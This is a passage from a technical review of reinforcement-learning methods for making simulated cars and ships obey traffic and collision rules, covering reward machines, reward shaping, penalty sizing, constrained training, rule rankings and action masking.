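The four-state machine records that a duty arose, but not how long ago. That is not enough for a ship that must turn within 130 seconds of the start of a crossing encounter. One solution is to give the agent its complete history, but the input then grows with every time step.

Bozkurt and colleagues add clocks to the machine instead. When a duty with a deadline arises, the machine opens an entry in a memory list and starts a clock. The entry moves to an accepting state if the agent fulfils the duty in time, or permanently to a rejecting state if the clock passes the deadline. A ship with three overlapping encounters needs three clocks, so the list can grow long. In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues limited the list to 50 entries and treated any further entry as a failure.

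At each step, the machine gives a small reward based on the weighted share of entries in accepting states. A measurement close to a threshold counts as partly satisfying it, so the reward also depends on the size of the margin. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee does not cover policies with lower returns, which include most trained policies.

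The experiments used five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. In each, the agent had to move a point beyond 3 on a line and then beyond −3, without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required it to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 time steps of visiting either region. The comparison agents received robustness as their reward. Some were also given the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements, while others had a recurrent neural network that could learn what to remember.

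Without the deadline, the comparison agents matched the agents trained with the reward machine in one of the five tasks and did worse in the other four. With the deadline, their performance dropped sharply, while the agents trained with the machine satisfied the formula at or near the best possible rate. This is good evidence that deadlines are hard to learn from robustness and a general-purpose memory. The comparison agents had neither the machine's memory nor its reward, so it is less clear which of the two made the difference. None of the tasks involved another driver or ship.

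Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use temporal logic more sparingly. They write the reward machine by hand and use short formulas to detect the events that move it from one state to another. In their motorway simulation, the agent is tailgating if it has been too close to a car ahead for ten consecutive time steps. A driver is therefore not penalised when another car has just cut in, which is also the case under German law. They also varied the penalty for staying out of the right-hand lane and found that this changed how often the agent kept to that lane. An engineer can read such a machine and see which event caused a penalty, which is much harder with a large automaton generated by software from a formula.

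### Verdicts that arrive late

Some verdicts can't be reached at the time the agent acts. For example, suppose a ship must turn 20 degrees to starboard within the first 130 seconds of a crossing. If it has turned only 5 degrees after 100 seconds, it has neither fulfilled nor broken that duty, because it still has 30 seconds left.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues handle this with a robustness interval, which gives the lowest and highest values that the final robustness could still take. For the ship, the lower end is 5 − 20 = −15, and the upper end depends on how far the ship could still turn. The verdict is undecided as long as the interval contains both negative and positive numbers. For car A, the verdict is certain as soon as the gap falls to 17 metres, because the final robustness of an "always" rule cannot rise above its lowest value so far, which is −3.

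Waiting until the verdict is certain weakens the training signal. With one-second time steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 10 that arrives 130 seconds after the ship should have begun to turn has a discounted value of only 2.7 at the moment of decision. The learner also has to work out which of 130 actions caused the penalty.

Engineers can instead reward the agent along the way, but these rewards can easily teach the wrong behavior. If a car earns 2 points for every step in which it brakes near a junction, it can collect more points by repeatedly braking and speeding up. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them.

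In their method, potential-based shaping, engineers choose a potential Φ(s), a score for how promising each state s is. For every step from s to s′, the agent receives an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays the gain back when it leaves.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0 while a car approaches a junction at speed, 2 while it slows down, 4 while it waits at the line, and 0 once the run is over. A car that slows down, waits and crosses receives additional rewards of 1.8, 1.6 and −4. After discounting, these add up to 1.8 + 1.44 − 3.24 = 0. A car that drives straight through stays at a potential of 0, so it also receives 0. The shaping gives the careful car 1.8 as soon as it slows down, but does not change the difference between the two cars' returns.

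This works for any potential because, when the discounted additional rewards are added up, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Shaping thus leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential is zero in every state where a run can end. If runs never end, it is enough that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misreading of this result by explaining that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive additional rewards, though no policy can raise its total return by looping.

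The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to miss. If the potential stays at 4 after a lawful crossing, the last additional reward is −0.4 instead of −4, and the careful car's total rises from 0 to about 2.9. Nobody chose this bonus for crossing lawfully, and a different potential would have produced a different one. When a task rewards only reaching a goal, zero final potentials give every run that misses the goal the same return. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore drops the requirement to speed up learning, at the risk of changing which policy is best. That is a poor trade-off when the reward has to represent a legal duty.

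Engineers otherwise have a lot of freedom in choosing the potential. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potential is a bad guide or changes during training. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. The potential can therefore rise when a reward machine moves from Ordinary road to Stopped, giving the agent immediate credit for stopping.

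The guarantee also means that shaping cannot teach an agent to obey a rule when breaking it yields a higher return under the original reward. In the earlier numerical example, pulling out was worth 9 and waiting 6.2, so shaping would only help the car learn to pull out sooner. Making waiting worth more than pulling out requires a penalty or some other change to the agent's objective.

### How large the penalty should be

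Suppose that waiting and then crossing is worth 5, running the junction is worth 7 and never crossing is worth 0. The agent loses P whenever it runs the junction. The checker also makes mistakes and wrongly flags a share f of lawful crossings, each of which costs P as well. The average returns are then:

- wait and cross: 5 − fP
- run the junction: 7 − P
- never cross: 0

Waiting has to beat running the junction, so 5 − fP must be greater than 7 − P, which means that P must be greater than 2/(1 − f). Waiting also has to beat never crossing, so 5 − fP must be greater than 0, which means that P must be less than 5/f. If the checker wrongly flags 30 per cent of lawful crossings, P must lie between about 2.9 and 16.7:

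| Penalty P, with f = 0.3 | Wait and cross | Run the junction | Never cross | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 6 | 0 | To run the junction |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | To wait and cross |
| 20 | −1 | −13 | 0 | To stay where it is |

If the penalty is too small, the agent still finds it worthwhile to break the rule. Too large a penalty makes the agent stall, because the risk of a false alarm outweighs the benefit of crossing. An engineer who keeps raising the penalty in response to violations can therefore move the agent directly from violating to stalling. The lower and upper limits on the penalty are equal at f = 5/7, or about 71 per cent, where a penalty of 7 makes all three choices worth exactly 0. At any higher error rate, no penalty prevents both failures.

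With a perfect checker, P has no upper limit, because f is 0. A checker that misses violations raises the lower limit. If it misses 40 per cent of them and wrongly flags 30 per cent of lawful crossings, P must be above 6.7. If it misses none but still wrongly flags 30 per cent, and traffic lengthens waits enough to reduce the value of a lawful crossing to 3, the range shrinks to between 5.7 and 10.

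A penalty that suits the average error rate can still fail at particular junctions. Suppose the checker flags every crossing at one junction in ten and makes no mistakes elsewhere. If the same 10 per cent error rate were spread evenly across junctions, any penalty between 2.2 and 50 would work. But at the faulty junction, waiting is worth 5 − P and running is worth 7 − P, so running is always worth more than waiting. If the agent can tell the junctions apart, it will run the faulty one when P is below 7 and refuse to cross it when P is above 7. Engineers should therefore measure false alarms by type of situation before they set the penalty.

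They can also penalise stalling directly. Braoui and colleagues give their car 2 points for stopping when it should and take away 10 when it stops without a reason. In the example above, a penalty of 10 for never crossing would raise the upper limit on P from 16.7 to 50. However, penalising stalling requires a second reliable test, because if the program wrongly classifies a necessary stop as needless, it penalises the car for giving way.

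An agent may also stall when crossing is the better choice because it has not practised crossing enough. In their pole-balancing experiment, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent 2 points a step once it had reached one region and 10 points a step in a second region on the other side. Some of the ten training runs stayed in the first region and scored about 800 in total. When the researchers ended every episode in which the cart stayed on the first side for 300 consecutive steps within a set period, all ten runs eventually reached about 3,000. An engineer could similarly end a driving episode if a car waits at an empty junction for a minute.

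### A planner guided by robustness

In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) used robustness to make a conventional planner look further ahead. On its own, their planner considers only the next 2 seconds, so it can enter a situation where a violation 2.1 seconds away is already unavoidable. Suppose a car is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. Every path the planner compares may be lawful for the next 2 seconds, even though the car no longer has room to return to the right-hand lane before the sign.

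Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the expected return from each state. Huang and colleagues replaced the actor with the planner. Every half second, the planner generates possible paths, discards those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. That cost includes the critic's estimate with its sign reversed. This raises the cost of paths to states from which the critic predicts violations, even if the violations would occur beyond the planner's 2-second horizon.

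They trained the critic on three German motorway rules, one at a time, for 20,000 steps each:

- Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
- Do not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to the left, except when that traffic is congested or slow.
- Stay in the rightmost lane where a no-overtaking sign applies. (This is stricter than the sign, which forbids overtaking but not driving alone in the left lane.)

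The traffic came from 100 scenarios in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The scenarios contained no signs banning overtaking, so Huang and colleagues inserted one at a random place in each. For each rule, the reward gave robustness a weight of 10 and progress towards the destination a weight of 8. Training on each rule separately avoided having to weight the rules against each other, but anyone who uses several of the critics together still has to choose those weights.

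The progress reward was necessary because the critic adds up all the reward still to come. If a car earns 1 point per step for compliance and γ is 0.99, as it was here, the critic's value is about 63 points at 100 steps from the destination and less than 10 at 10 steps. Using this critic to guide a planner therefore encourages delay. Huang and colleagues noticed the drop in value near the destination and added a reward that grows with the distance covered. They did not write it as a difference of potentials, so the guarantee for shaping does not apply. The added reward changes the agent's goal, which was necessary because the agent had earned reward only for obeying the rules.

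The results are clearer about what the critic learned than about how the car behaved. For the safe-distance rule, the critic eventually explained about 90 per cent of the variation in returns. Its estimates for driving faster than traffic on the left remained unstable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the many interactions between vehicles that the rule involves. For the no-overtaking rule, they compared the critic with a planner that evaluates robustness only at the present moment. The critic's values began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for the planner. The critic's values also fell earlier in the left lane, from which a car needs more time to move over.

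Those 20 additional metres give a car travelling at 15 m/s about 1.3 seconds more to change lanes. Some of the advantage may come from better information, since the critic's input included signs up to 100 metres away while the ordinary planner detected them only within 50.

Huang and colleagues conclude that their method can predict and prevent violations, but they support this with maps of the critic's estimates and training curves, and give no violation rates for either planner. A critic can predict returns accurately even if the car keeps breaking the rule. During training on the safe-distance rule, the average reward per episode fell from about 300 to 150 and stayed there, which they suggest may be due to early overfitting. The study makes a good case that a critic trained on robustness can recognise trouble beyond the planner's horizon. Testing whether the car then breaks fewer rules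 would require running both planners through the same traffic and counting the violations.

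## Weighing several rules against the task

A car has to give way, keep to the speed limit, stay in its lane and still reach its destination. Most engineers combine these demands into one reward by giving each a weight and adding them up. Others set a limit on violations or rank the rules.

### What a weighted sum trades away

Suppose a car reaches a junction at the same moment as a tractor coming from the right. At each one-second step, the car's reward is its speed as a share of its top speed. It loses 5 points if it fails to give way. If it does give way, it has to follow the tractor and earns 0.1 points less each second than if it had driven ahead. After 50 seconds, this loss equals the penalty, so if the car can't overtake for longer than that, it earns more by cutting in.

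Discounting changes the break-even point. With a discount factor of 0.99, cutting in earns a higher return if the car would otherwise spend at least 69 seconds behind the tractor. With a factor of 0.9, the lost speed never adds up to more than 1 point, so the car always gives way. Whether the car obeys the law therefore depends on the discount factor and the length of the road beyond the junction, neither of which affects who has priority.

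A penalty larger than any possible gain would solve this. In the example, the gain from driving 0.1 faster cannot exceed 10 points with a discount factor of 0.99, so a penalty of 11 is enough. But a car that would otherwise stand still could gain up to 100 points by moving at top speed. Very large penalties can also make an agent stall when the rule checker makes mistakes.

A weighted sum also trades the rules against each other. Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, trained simulated cars with the reward

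r = v/v_max − (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃),

where v is the car's speed and each b is 1 if the car is breaking a rule and 0 if not. The rules told cars to slow down at intersections, to keep a stopping distance and to stay in the right-hand lane when it was free. All three weights were 1. A car that drives too close to the one ahead and is also in the wrong lane therefore loses 2 points per step, while a car that speeds through an intersection loses only 1. A crash had no penalty of its own. In one version of the experiment, crashed cars stood still for a while and then rejoined the traffic, so a crash cost roughly ten steps of reward, or at most 10 points. Breaking one rule for ten steps, which is two seconds, cost the same.

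The cars trained with these penalties had fewer collisions than cars trained without them, and drove more slowly. When the researchers increased the traffic to as many as 80 cars, collisions kept rising among the cars trained without penalties but stayed much lower among the others. None of the three rules gives one car priority over another, so the experiment does not show that penalties teach cars to yield.

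Talamini and colleagues describe rules in such a reward as guidelines rather than obligations. They see this as an advantage because a car can overtake where the rules forbid it if that is the only way to avoid a crash. But the same reward lets a car overtake illegally to save time whenever the reward for the time saved exceeds the penalty.

### What driving rewards did with several laws

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found that most published driving rewards were unweighted sums, in which a point of safety counted as much as a point of progress. Some engineers tuned weights by hand, although the best weights can vary with the manoeuvre. According to the review, rewards commonly lacked a mechanism for complying with several traffic laws at once, or for relaxing one when necessary. None strictly enforced the speed limit. The only work on right of way that the review cites, by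 Li and Czarnecki (2018), was also the only one that ranked its goals instead of adding them.

This was the state of the field in 2024, and later work has changed it only in part. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, arranges driving goals in a hierarchy and then turns the hierarchy back into a weighted sum. A run ends when the car crashes, leaves the road or reaches its destination, and each outcome has its own reward or penalty. Otherwise, the car loses 1 point at every step in which it breaks a traffic rule, and gains up to 1 for progress. Driving style has a weight of 0.25 and comfort about 0.06.

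With these values, a car on an empty road can score higher by running a red light than by waiting. While it waits, it loses 0.125 points a step for being slower than the desired speed. If it drives through at its top speed of 6 m/s, it gains 1 for progress but loses 1 for the violation and about 0.06 for exceeding the desired speed. The penalty is also the same however many rules the car breaks, so a car that is already speeding can run the light without further penalty.

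The team gave progress such a high weight because a car that gets little reward for moving may learn never to move. They tested the reward at junctions without traffic lights, so the problem with red lights could not appear. Adding a penalty for risky closeness to other vehicles cut collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent of runs at half the maximum traffic density, and from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent at full density. All the rewards they compared contained the same traffic-rule term, so the improvement came from the new penalty. The study names only speed limits and red lights as traffic rules in the reward. It leaves out yielding to pedestrians and does not report how often the cars broke a rule.

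### Setting a limit on violations

In constrained training, engineers keep violations out of the reward and set a limit on them:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

J_R is the expected return from the task, J_C is the expected cost of violations, and d is the limit. The usual way to solve this is to train the agent on

J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where λ (lambda), the multiplier, acts as the penalty for a violation. After each round of training, the program compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

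λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).

The step size α determines how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose J_C is the share of crossings at which the car fails to give way, d is 0.01, α is 50 and λ starts at 2.

1. In the first round, the car fails to give way at 5 per cent of crossings. The multiplier rises to 2 + 50 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4.
2. With the higher penalty, the car fails at only 0.4 per cent of crossings. The multiplier falls to 4 + 50 × (0.004 − 0.01) = 3.7.

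The penalty rises while the car breaks the rule more often than the limit d allows, and falls when the car is under the limit. Engineers choose d instead of guessing the size of the penalty. This choice is easier to discuss in public, because a regulator can form an opinion on "one failure in a hundred crossings" but hardly on "a penalty of 3.7".

The trouble is that J_C is an average. Suppose a car makes 10,000 crossings at which it has to give way, and at 100 of them the other road user is a cyclist:

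| Other road user | Crossings | Failures to give way | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9,900 | 0 | 0% |
| Cyclist | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

A car can keep its failures to yield within a limit of 1 per cent and still never give way to a cyclist. Training can easily produce such a policy because it maximises return within the limit. Cyclists take longer to clear a junction, so failing to yield to them saves the most time, and the policy with the highest return uses all its permitted violations on them. In law, however, a driver has a duty to give way in every encounter, and one who cuts off a cyclist can't defend himself by pointing to all the cars he has let through.

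Engineers can set a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each kind of encounter, but they then have to list the kinds in advance, and the rare ones provide little data. With 100 encounters, a limit of 1 per cent allows a single failure, so the measured rate will vary widely from one round to the next.

The effect of a limit on violations also depends on what it counts. If the limit is 1 per cent of all time steps and the car has a duty to yield in only 2 per cent of them, the car can break the rule in half the steps where it applies. Discounting loosens the limit further, because violations late in a trip count less towards it.

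### Temporal-logic rules as costs

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines constrained training with rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL). It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning method that keeps each policy change small. The program turns each rule into an automaton, much like a reward machine, that issues a cost when the agent breaks the rule. Each rule can have its own limit and multiplier, which partly provides the mechanism that the 2024 review found missing.

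They trained cars in the CARLA driving simulator, three times with each method:

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without limits | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO with a limit but no temporal logic | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| PPO with temporal-logic costs, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO with temporal-logic costs, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |

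The strict version's collision rate was 45 per cent lower than plain PPO's, but with three runs each and such wide spreads, chance could explain the difference. In the study's separate count of collisions, the strict version did worse, with 154.3 against 8.0 for plain PPO. When Zhang and colleagues varied the limit in a separate test, a value of 0.05, which lies between the two limits that did well, gave a collision rate of 0.273, worse than plain PPO's. The looser-limit version's progress is more convincing, since it completed far more of its route than plain PPO, but it still covered less than a quarter of the distance.

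The strict version also seems to have exceeded its limit, with an average cost of 0.25 against a limit of 0.02. The looser version stayed under its limit with 0.08. Including a constraint in the training objective doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will meet it. The paper's convergence theorem shows only that training settles near a point where small changes no longer help.

In their other simulation, a robot crossed coloured zones. It hit walls slightly less often with plain PPO (3.7 per cent) than with the two versions that used temporal logic (4.3 and 4.7 per cent). An agent with a limit but no temporal logic earned the highest reward by ignoring the rules about the order in which to visit the zones.

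In traffic, the study counted collisions, leaving the road or lane, heading errors, weaving, speeding and jerky steering as violations, but it did not measure right of way. Translating a rule into a formula can also easily go wrong. One of the study's example formulas requires that a green light eventually follow a car's entry into an intersection, so a car that runs a red light satisfies it as soon as the light changes.

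### Ranking the rules

Engineers can also avoid weights by ranking the rules. Under lexicographic ordering, the agent compares two options by the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. If giving way ranks above speed, no amount of time saved can justify cutting in front of the tractor.

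A strict ranking requires deciding which rule takes priority in every pair, including pairs nobody has thought about. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at the self-driving car company nuTonomy allow some of these priorities to stay undecided. In their system, a rule is a function that gives every possible course of events a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order, a ranking that allows ties and can leave some pairs of rules unranked (incomparable).

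The rulebook then ranks courses of events. Course x is at least as good as course y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on a higher-ranking rule.

One of their examples has an obstacle in the car's lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room:

| Rule | Stop | Squeeze past | Cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
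| Do not get blocked (highest) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane (middle) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep clear of the obstacle (middle) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the path short (lowest) | shortest | longer | longest |

The two middle rules are incomparable. Squeezing past does worse than stopping only on path length, and it makes up for this by doing better on a higher rule, because it doesn't leave the car blocked. Squeezing past is therefore at least as good as stopping. The reverse is not true, because stopping does worse on the highest rule and no rule above that could make up for it, so squeezing past is strictly better.

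Squeezing past and crossing the boundary are incomparable. Squeezing past does worse on clearance, crossing the boundary does worse on staying in lane, and they tie on the only higher-ranked rule. The engineers can accept either path or rank one of these two middle rules above the other. The car should squeeze past if staying in lane ranks higher, and cross the boundary if clearance does.

Censi and colleagues prove that engineers can add a missing priority, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom while preserving every strict preference already in the rulebook. A country's right-of-way rule would usually belong near the top, so adding it can reverse earlier verdicts, and engineers would have to check them again. Censi and colleagues think national regulations based on public discussion would ideally set the priorities.

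A car still has to choose a path, so developers resolve the rulebook's remaining ambiguities before a planner uses it. Turning the result into a reward is harder. If violation scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weights reproduce a strict ranking, because a lower rule can always outweigh a small enough difference on the top rule. The 2025 reward, with weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.06, therefore does not guarantee the priorities set by the rulebooks that inspired it.

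### When a tiny difference decides

Strict rankings have the opposite weakness to weighted sums, because they don't allow even a tiny violation of a higher-ranked rule in exchange for a large gain on a lower-ranked goal. Suppose giving way ranks above making progress, and a violation is scored by how hard the other driver has to brake. A car could cross now and make someone slow down at 0.1 m/s², or wait 40 seconds for a completely empty road. Under a strict ranking it always waits, and on a busy road it might never cross.

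In another, more serious example, Censi and colleagues prioritize avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault over avoiding those caused by others, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Applied strictly, the same ranking would make the car accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid causing a scrape.

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) designed a pass-or-fail test for driving that fails a car's path if their program can find a better one, even if only slightly better. They warn that this could fail far too many paths, and suggest adding a "Provisional Pass", which would lead to further investigation.

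One remedy is to tolerate small violations. The German test for priority to the right already does this, since it ignores braking below 1 m/s². But engineers have to be careful about how they define the tolerance. Suppose they treat two paths as tied whenever the braking they cause differs by less than 1 m/s², and then prefer the shorter wait:

| Path | Braking forced on the other driver | Wait |
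|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m/s² | 40 seconds |
| B | 0.9 m/s² | 20 seconds |
| C | 1.6 m/s² | 0 seconds |

B beats A because they tie on braking and B has the shorter wait. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because its braking is 1.4 m/s² lower. The comparison is circular, so the car has no best path. A fixed threshold avoids this. If braking below 1 m/s² counts as zero, A and B comply and C does not, so B wins with a shorter wait than A. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and Abouelazm and colleagues count this as a drawback of ranked rewards in their review.

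Engineers can also put several rules on the same level. Xiao and colleagues rank avoiding collisions first, lane keeping and the speed limit together below it, and comfort last. They compare paths by their worst score on the highest level that either path violates. In their example, one path scores 0.35 and another 0.40 on the shared level, so the first is chosen regardless of comfort. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge equal rules into a weighted sum, so that a small gain on one rule can no longer completely override the other. This brings back weights, but only among rules that someone has declared equally important. Giving way should not share a level with comfort or travel time, because that would bring back the tractor problem.

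### Punishments from a theorem prover

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) tested both weights and rankings in training. A program describes the current situation as a list of facts and adds the norms that apply. A theorem prover then uses these to determine whether the agent's action is forbidden. If it is, the agent receives a punishment of −1.

The prover is useful when a rule depends on definitions. Neufeld's agent played a small version of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character collects food and avoids ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a special pellet, the ghost turns blue and he can eat it for 200 points. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent, define eating a person as not benevolent, and count eating a blue ghost as eating a person. The prover derives a ban on eating the blue ghost from these norms, so nobody has to write that ban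 directly.

The agent learned two estimates for each action, one for the return from the game and one for the return from punishments. The weighted version chose the action with the highest

Q_game + w × Q_punishment,

where w is a positive weight. The ranked version kept only the actions with the highest Q_punishment and chose the one with the highest Q_game among them. After 9,000 training games, Neufeld tested the agents on 1,000 more, with and without a supervisor that blocked forbidden actions:

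| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game only | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Weighted or ranked | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Trained on the game only, with supervisor | 46.6% | 0 |
| Weighted or ranked, with supervisor | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The weighted and ranked agents got identical results. They ate the ghost about one sixth as often as the agent trained only on the game, but they still ate it in roughly one game in seven, which is a poor record when the rule forbids it outright. Blocking alone prevented every violation in these games but made the agent play badly, because it had not learned to plan around the prohibition. Training and blocking together gave the best results.

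In a larger maze with two ghosts, a table of estimates was no longer practical, so the agent calculated the estimates from a few features of the situation. The weighted agent ate about 0.02 ghosts of each colour per game, compared with more than 0.8 for an agent trained only on the game. The ranked agent stood still at its starting point, where it could not break any rule. A strict ranking gives an agent no reason to move if moving carries even a small estimated risk of a violation.

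Neufeld then added a norm that permitted eating blue ghosts. In the small game, both agents again behaved exactly like the one trained only on the game. In the larger maze, the weighted agent still avoided blue ghosts after training with the new norm, because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. After Neufeld separated the colours in the features, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. A car trained to treat cyclists and motorcyclists differently would have the same problem if its inputs did not distinguish between them.

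### Does the size of the punishment matter?

Neufeld claims that the method works regardless of how large the punishment is. The proof is about policies that collect as little punishment as possible. If the punishment doubles, the total doubles for every policy, so the policy with the least punishment stays the same. This is correct, but it covers only the punishments, and the agent is also trained to score points in the game.

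For the weighted agent, only the product of the weight and the punishment matters. Suppose the weight is 300 and eating the ghost adds 200 points. A punishment of −1 then subtracts 300 points, so the agent leaves the ghost alone, but a punishment of −0.5 subtracts only 150, so the agent eats it. Neufeld relies on an earlier proof that a suitable weight exists, provided at least one policy minimises punishment from every state. An engineer still has to find that weight, and find it again if the punishment changes. The experiments use a punishment of −1 throughout, so they don't test the claim either.

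For the ranked agent, the claim is true only if the agent tolerates no violations. It then compares punishments only with other punishments, so their scale makes no difference. But an engineer might want to loosen the ranking, because the strict version produced an agent that never moved in the larger maze. Suppose the looser ranking treats all actions with an expected punishment above −0.5 as equally good. An action certain to cause one violation falls below that threshold if the punishment is −1, but an action leading to four violations still passes if the punishment is −0.1.

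## Penalising a violation or blocking it: an experiment with ships

Neufeld's Pac-Man agents did best when forbidden actions were both penalised in training and blocked during play. Krasowski and Althoff compared penalties with blocking on a task closer to real traffic, training simulated ships to reach a goal while another ship crossed their path. Some ships got a penalty meant to encourage compliance with the COLREGs, and others could choose only from actions that a program had already checked.

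### The task and the three agents

The trained ship is a 175-metre container vessel. It has a little over 28 minutes to reach a patch of open sea, 400 metres long and 60 metres wide, about 4.5 kilometres from its starting point. Every 10 seconds it chooses one of seven accelerations and one of seven turning rates. The second ship keeps a nearly constant course and speed whatever the trained ship does, so it never gives way, even when the trained ship is the stand-on vessel.

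Dangerous encounters are rare in traffic records, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 of them, using 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. They trained three types of agent:

- The agent with no rule term gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for a collision. Other terms reward progress and penalise stopping, unusual speeds and straying from the direct route.
- The penalty agent has the same reward plus a penalty that depends on the other ship's distance, direction and speed.
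- The masked agent has the penalty agent's reward, but a program also restricts it to actions that comply with the formalised rules. It loses half a point for every step in which an emergency controller has to take over.

They trained each type ten times with different random seeds, for three million steps each, which is nearly a year of simulated sailing.

### How the mask works

Researchers often use the term "shield" for a program that keeps a trained agent within permitted actions. After the agent chooses a forbidden action, a shield can replace it or shift it to a permitted one. Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Suppose a policy assigns a probability of 0.8 to holding course, 0.15 to a gentle starboard turn and 0.05 to a sharp one. If the mask removes "hold course", the two turns keep their proportions, and their probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

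To decide what to remove, the program first has to know which rule applies. It uses a statechart, a diagram of the situations a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another:

| Situation | Actions the agent can still choose |
|---|---|
| No encounter | All ordinary actions |
| Stand-on vessel | Hold course and speed |
| Give-way vessel (crossing, head-on or overtaking) | Turns that begin a compliant manoeuvre |
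| Emergency | Only the emergency controller's action |

The statechart stays in a give-way state until the ships are off their collision course or an emergency begins. The trained ship's duty to give way therefore doesn't end if the angle between the ships changes halfway through a turn.

In a give-way state, the program then searches for compliant manoeuvres. For a ship approaching from starboard, it works as follows:

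1. It takes the starboard turns that change the ship's course by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. A turning rate of 0.012 radians per second, for example, gives about 27 degrees.
2. It simulates each turn for 40 seconds, assuming that the other ship holds its course and speed.
3. It accepts the turn if the ships keep a safety margin throughout and are no longer on a collision course at the end.
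4. If no manoeuvre passes, it adds another 40 seconds, in which the ship either keeps turning or sails on at the same or a higher speed, and checks again. It gives up after 200 seconds.

The agent may choose any first turn from which the search found a complete manoeuvre. It must then follow one of the verified continuations until the encounter is resolved. A mask that checked only the next 40 seconds could let the ship begin a turn that it could not finish without breaking the rules.

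The search relies on the other ship sailing steadily. In case it doesn't, the program also calculates every position the other ship could reach in the next 180 seconds if it accelerated in any direction at up to 0.045 m/s², which could carry it about 730 metres off its present course. If the trained ship would enter this area by holding its course and speed, the emergency controller takes over. It usually steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. If the other ship is coming almost straight at the trained ship, the controller turns the trained ship 90 degrees first. If the other ship is approaching from behind and is still far away, the controller speeds up instead. Engineers wrote these manoeuvres by hand, so the trained policy plays no part in them.

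### Results on the constructed encounters

| Agent | Goal reached | Average episode | Collisions | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule term | 86.8% | 566 s | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Penalty | 90.7% | 544 s | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Masked | 86.3% | 647 s | 0% | 0 |
| No rule term, mask added after training | 44.0% | 678 s | 0% | 0 |
| Penalty, mask added after training | 47.6% | 702 s | 0% | 0 |

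The penalty reduced violations by only about 15 per cent, and in 600 test encounters a typical penalised agent collided about 17 times, compared with 19 for one trained without the penalty. The masked agent had no violations or collisions, even during training, when the other two types kept colliding in about 5 per cent of encounters. But its episodes were longer than the penalised agent's, and it reached the goal less often. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that its task was harder because it often had to complete an avoidance manoeuvre before it could steer freely, which also gave it less opportunity to explore.

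The absence of violations was expected, because the same formulas define what the mask permits and what counts as a violation. This result mainly confirms that the software works. The absence of collisions is more informative, because the proof does not rule them out. The COLREGs do not define which emergency manoeuvre minimises risk, so Krasowski and Althoff could not formally verify their emergency controller. There were no collisions in 6,000 test runs (ten agents with 600 encounters each), which is strong evidence that the controller avoids them, but only in encounters like these.

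It is less clear that following the COLREGs prevented the collisions. Krasowski and Althoff interpret their training results that way, but the masked agent also had the emergency controller, which steered in about 6 per cent of time steps. The unmasked agents had no similar controller. Separating the two effects would require testing an agent with the emergency controller but without the mask for ordinary encounters.

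### What counts as a violation

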